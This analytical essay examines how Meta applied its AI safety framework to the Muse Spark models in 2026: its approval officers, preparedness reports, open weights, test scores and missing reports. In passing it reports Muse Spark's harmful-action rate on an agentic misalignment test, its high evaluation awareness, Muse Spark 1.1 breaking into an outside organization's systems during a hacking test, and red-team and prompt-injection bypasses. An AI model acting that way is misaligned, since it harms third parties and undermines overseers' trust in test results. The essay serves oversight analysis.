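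Zuckerberg has been less keen on limits from outside the company. In September he distanced Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown and argued that each company must make sure its own technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). On that view, the safety of Meta's technology depends mostly on the company's internal checks.

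### What openness does to the power to refuse

The best argument for open release is that it limits the power of people like Wang and Zuckerberg, who cannot change or take back a downloaded copy. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders repeat Meta's safety tests, which is valuable when the officer who approves a model also supervises the people who test it. A researcher independent of Meta can show that the official assessment was wrong without risking a promotion.

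Zuckerberg also said that open models help people defend themselves. He said Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had relied on open models to fix vulnerabilities after a security incident. He argued that one person with sole access to a superhuman hacker could break into almost anything, but that everyone's systems would become more secure if everyone had one.

Much of this argues for wide access, which doesn't require publishing weights. His other example, in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, would work just as well with a free app. Publishing weights matters if people fear that Meta will misuse its control of the app or lose interest in providing it. That fear is reasonable, but it supports a narrower case for openness than the essay suggests. Outside tests of a published model also come too late to affect the decision to publish it.

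An approver who publishes weights, however, gives up the power to correct a mistake. In his plan for biological and chemical risk, Zuckerberg wrote that there are few precedents for judging how likely such attacks are, and that companies should adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". If such examples emerged from Muse Spark Open, Meta could only make the next model safer. It would also be less likely to see them, because it cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer.

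Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, when the more pressing question is whether people can control these systems at all. This criticism of the essay is fair because spreading copies of a model among many owners keeps any one of them from dominating the others, but does not make the model do what its owner wants. According to Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre, another critic, rejected the choice between open and closed and called for governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development.

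Meta's practice of releasing a model's weights some time after a closed release is a sensible compromise, because the company can watch for misuse before it gives up control. Its preparedness reports are also supposed to include what it learns from earlier deployments. But the delay is useful only if someone can still block the release of the weights when it ends. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 more than two months before Meta released them, so an officer who found a serious problem in September would have had to ask him to break that promise.

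## April to December 2026, how the named owners' rules were applied

Muse Spark, launched on 8 April 2026, was the first model that Meta released under the rewritten framework. Outsiders can follow how Meta applied the new rules mainly through its preparedness reports. Meta promised that each report would describe the "internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". It published reports on three closed Muse models between April and July, but does not appear to have published any on the next two.

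### Muse Spark's high rating

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta had presented the report as one of its launch-day publications, so 28 April may be the date of a revision. If not, the public waited almost three weeks for the evidence on a model already in use in Meta's assistant.

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, and "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks and loss of control. With safeguards in place, it rated all three "moderate or lower", as the framework requires for deployment.

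Part of the evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Muse Spark scored 49.7%. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June, gives Llama 4 Maverick's score on the same test as 26.1%. Meta published no results on biological weapons when it released Llama 4, so this score came out 14 months after the model became publicly available to download.

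Meta also tested Muse Spark on the main obstacles to acquiring, producing and using such weapons. It scored 66.7% on chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an attack. An unnamed open-weight model scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%, so people could already download a model about as capable. Under the 2025 framework, which compared a new model with existing AI, assessors could have concluded that Muse Spark added little and rated it moderate, but Meta rated it high. This is the best available evidence that April's change of standard affected a decision.

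There is less public evidence for lowering the rating again. With its safeguards, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, compared with the 80% that the framework gives as an example of an acceptable minimum. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% and GPT-5.4 75.4%. Meta also monitors users for persistent or long-term misuse, but it withheld the details because publishing them would weaken the protection. That is a good reason, but outsiders therefore have to trust the assessors on much of what separates a high rating from a moderate one.

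The framework covers skilled groups that develop biological weapons with new capabilities, and Meta thought Muse Spark might pose a similar risk there. But it postponed the full assessment of that risk until a future deployment required it, and focused on known weapons, which it considered more relevant to a model available only in its own products.

The cyber rating seems to have followed the framework's two steps. According to figures Meta published in July, Muse Spark solved 72.0% of one set of hacking challenges on the first attempt. With ten attempts at each, it would almost certainly have exceeded the 75% cutoff that triggers harder tests, assuming Meta counted these as simple challenges. It solved none of ten longer attack scenarios in the harder tests, which is consistent with a final rating of moderate.

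### A score just inside the limit

The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score on an agentic misalignment test, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions while working as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%.

Meta published the limit and launched the model on the same day, so the two officers who confirm the framework could have known the score when they settled on the limit. There is no evidence that they chose 50% to let Muse Spark pass, and Meta called the figure illustrative. But people may suspect it, because Muse Spark only just met the limit and two leading competitors beat it easily. Meta could avoid this suspicion by having someone outside the division set the limit before the test. It could also lower the limit now, because the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 1.1%.

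Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognized that it was being tested. This raised another doubt about the results, because such a model might behave well only during tests. Meta investigated and found that evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision.

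Muse Spark's output included a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. The difference supports relying on private tests when approving a model. But relying on them makes the approval harder for the public to check, since outsiders can rerun only the public tests, which Meta considers less reliable.

### Outside testers and the sign-off

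An external human red team found a few ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. For the June report, consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio helped Meta model threats, design experiments and interpret results.

The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of tests built by researchers at the university and Scale AI. This is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny because Meta's own scientists ran the tests and Meta part-owns Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's former company.

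These people helped Meta to assess the model. Meta did not describe any of them as checking whether its officers had followed the framework.

In its account of governance, Meta called the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk the "key decision-makers" on Muse Spark's risk thresholds. They consulted legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended in "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations". The two officers therefore rated the model together, as the framework requires, but Meta did not say that either of them approved its deployment. The framework contradicts itself on whether the Director can approve a model alone, and the release of Muse Spark, the first model released under it, did not settle the question.

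The report lists the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team as authors. MSL is Meta Superintelligence Labs, Wang's division, so at least one of the teams assessing models worked under him by April 2026. The author list doesn't show where Llama 4's testers had worked, or whether the October 2025 cuts affected them.

### From two named offices to none

Muse Spark Contemplating, the subject of the June report, has several agents work on a problem together and reason for longer. Meta repeated only some of the tests and gave the model the same ratings as Muse Spark. It assumed that the model was no better at carrying out cyberattacks, because people could use it only in a chat window without the necessary tools. The model scored 82.5% on MASK, the honesty test, down from 89.1% for Muse Spark but far above the framework's example minimum of 40%. Meta again mentioned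 both offices, this time as "key decision-makers" who provided oversight.

Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger step because Meta opened it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, which *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* gives as the launch date, so this report was on time. Before safeguards, the model remained high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. For the first time, Meta also could not rule out a high rating for cyberattacks.

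The model's score on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%, but its score on the longer attack scenarios had risen only from zero to 0.5%. Even that small rise might matter, because the framework gives completing a single difficult network challenge as an example of a result that makes a high rating definite. Meta reported that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area. Many of the safety scores had also improved. In tests by Gray Swan, a security company, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded in 0.3% of first attempts, down from 6.1%.

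Meta no longer mentioned the Chief AI Officer or the Director in its account of governance. It wrote only that it had developed and evaluated the model consistently with the framework, "including oversight and decision-making processes". The same two people may well have made every decision, but Meta had promised to detail the process behind each recommendation to deploy. It disclosed less about that process than it had in April, even though this model might have been high-risk in two areas.

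| Model | Launch (2026) | Safety report | Rating before safeguards | Offices named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Dated 28 April | High: chemical and biological | Both |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Unclear | Dated 3 June | High: chemical and biological | Both |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Dated 9 July | High: chemical and biological; not ruled out: cyber | Neither |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | None apparent for the closed model | Not established | Not established |
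| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | None apparent | Not established | Not established |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Model card at launch | Not established | Not established |

### Missing reports and a delayed setting

Releasing a model without a report doesn't necessarily breach the framework. Meta is supposed to publish one when it trains a model from scratch, uses substantially more computing power than it did for the last model with a report, or makes changes that materially increase a model's dangerous capabilities. Meta could argue that versions 1.2 and 1.3 needed no report because they were smaller updates that met none of these conditions. Outsiders can't check that argument without some of the results a report would contain. But Meta promised a full evaluation report for version 1.2 when it released the weights in October.

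The case for a report on version 1.3 is stronger, because Meta thought part of the release needed more testing. Meta launched the model on 2 September without "max reasoning", the setting that lets it reason the most before answering. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said the setting would come "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". More reasoning can make a model more capable, and the framework calls for testing a model at its strongest, so a separate test made sense.

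This is the clearest public case of Meta holding back part of a Muse model for safety reasons. It shows that unfinished tests could delay part of a release. But the delay did little to disrupt the launch, since customers got the rest of the model on the planned day. Meta did not disclose who ordered the delay, and it is unclear when the tests ended or what they found.

Mark Zuckerberg also cited a delay in September as evidence of caution. Kanchwala reports in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* that Meta had postponed the rollout of Muse, its personal agent, for additional checks. Zuckerberg argued that companies face serious liability if their AI causes harm, and said that Meta works with external evaluators. Liability gives a chief executive a reason to back an officer who wants more time, though that reason is strongest for harms that a court could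 trace to the product.

Muse Wonder is more clearly a model that needs a report. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model and a second version, Muse Wonder Full, as Meta's most capable, built on larger base models than the Muse Spark series. Meta designed them to work as agents for long periods, trying other approaches when something fails and checking with the user before important actions. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the protections the next day. Meta linked a model card to the launch and included a safety section in its announcement, so Muse Wonder isn't one of the models that seem to lack a report.

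### The August break-in

On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organization's computer systems during a safety test. Irregular, an outside company, was measuring how well the model could complete a hacking exercise. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet but was not, because of what Meta called a misconfiguration by Irregular. The organization had no part in the test, and Meta did not identify it. This account comes from a letter that Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg two days later, citing press reports. She noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in similar breaches.

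Blunt Rochester called this "emergent, autonomous behavior". A less alarming explanation is that a model told to hack something found a real target where there should have been only practice ones. If the environment was the main cause, Irregular and whoever at Meta should have checked its setup are responsible. If the model would have targeted outsiders anyway, the people who trained it and rated its risk of loss of control as moderate or lower bear more of the responsibility. Both explanations may be partly true. The senator asked Meta whether it had rerun the model under varied conditions, which is a good way to find out.

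The break-in supports Meta's caution in July, when the company would not rule out that the model without safeguards was high-risk. The model had scored almost zero on the longer attack scenarios but still breached a real organization. The break-in doesn't contradict Meta's rating of the product, because Meta rated it assuming safeguards that testers commonly remove.

In the framework, Meta committed to promptly update a model's preparedness report if the model was involved in a major incident, and a breach of a third party's systems would seem to qualify. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 dates from four weeks before the disclosure, and it is unclear whether Meta has since updated it. The framework also requires Meta to consider incidents involving related models when it assesses a new one.

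That second rule applied immediately, because Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on the day it disclosed the break-in, according to *Muse Spark 1.2*, a page by the benchmarking company Vals AI. Meta was still investigating when Blunt Rochester wrote her letter, so someone approved the new model before the company had finished working out what the previous one had done. This could be defensible if Meta already knew that the cause lay in the test environment. A preparedness report on version 1.2 would have been the place to explain the decision.

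### Who may reduce a model's safeguards

Blunt Rochester asked what process Meta follows before running a model with fewer refusals on cyber requests, inside or outside the company, and "who at Meta is authorized to approve such a configuration". She also asked whether the teams had followed Meta's internal approval procedures, whether Meta staff monitored the test as it happened, and what happened to anyone who broke the rules. She wanted written answers by 7 September. It is unclear whether Meta provided them.

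The Chief AI Officer and the Director are in charge of testing, so one of them should be responsible for a test like Irregular's, but the framework's approval rules are about deployment. Meta typically tests a model before adding safeguards, which is necessary to find out what it can do. Although a model without safeguards is more dangerous than the product, the framework doesn't explicitly require anyone to approve each such test, or either officer to confirm that the test environment is secure.

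Using a contractor makes the gap worse. Meta supplied the model and Irregular supplied the environment, so each could have assumed that the other had checked the barrier to the internet. No public evidence shows what either assumed. A simple rule would require the Director or a named deputy to sign off on every outside test of a model with reduced safeguards, after someone has tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the environment. This would delay most tests by a few hours and let Meta answer the senator's question in one line.

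### The Virtue AI hires

In late June, six weeks before the disclosure, Meta had hired the three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of their team. Virtue AI made tools that attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses, block harmful behaviour while the systems run, and help with AI governance. According to Axios, an internal post described keeping increasingly capable agents safe, reliable and trustworthy as "foundational". Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus.

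By 2 October Meta was letting the Virtue AI employees go. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that he also said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. Ten days later Meta launched Muse Wonder, a model designed for the kind of agents that the Virtue AI team had joined Meta to make safer.

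Stone's explanation may be accurate. Companies that hire a whole team at once often find that the team doesn't fit, and a start-up's founders may dislike working in a large division. A clash of work styles could also mean a disagreement about how much testing a product needs, but no source reports such a disagreement.

The departures probably had little effect on the framework's risk assessments. None of the three founders reported to the Director, and the preparedness team had published its first report before they arrived. The departures may have mattered more for the safety of Meta's products. The founders could also have been useful critics because Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, NIST. Meta's assurance that safety work continues is hard to assess without knowing who took over the founders' work.

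### The unidentified Director

No public source appears to name the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta refers to the position in the framework and in the April and June reports, but does not say who holds it.

Those reports list Summer Yue as the contact for correspondence in April, Yue and Nathaniel Li in June, and Li alone in July. This does not show that either of them is the Director, because companies often name a lead author or someone who can answer technical questions as the contact. A change of contact also need not mean a change of job.

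Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Director has the experience or seniority to disagree with Wang, or whether the post has been vacant or filled by someone new since June. Meta could have replaced a Director who objected to a release without outsiders noticing, which would be harder to do with Wang.

Wang was still Chief AI Officer in late November, when he warned publicly that superintelligence was coming soon. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over AI that improved itself without any constraints. He also criticized people in the industry who treat such an outcome as inevitable, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". This suggests that the person who approves Meta's models takes loss of control seriously. The public can also hold him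 to his warnings by comparing them with the models he approves, which it cannot do with the Director.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Meta and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House announced that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

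Meta may already meet the first requirement, because its preparedness team has been publishing reports since April. That depends on whether the standards will allow a safety team to report to the executive who builds the models. If they don't, Meta would have to move the Director's office out of Wang's division or create a second team elsewhere.

The auditor would be a bigger change than Apollo Research and Irregular, which test models, because it could examine the company itself. It could ask who approved Muse Spark 1.2 on the day of the disclosure, whether the two officers have ever disagreed about a rating, and who allowed a model with reduced safeguards to leave the company. Zuckerberg said in September that company leaders would review auditors' reports, but it is unclear whether Meta had chosen an auditor by early December.

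The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Until then, an auditor could at least check Meta against its own framework, but it would first have to decide which of the two passages on approval to apply.
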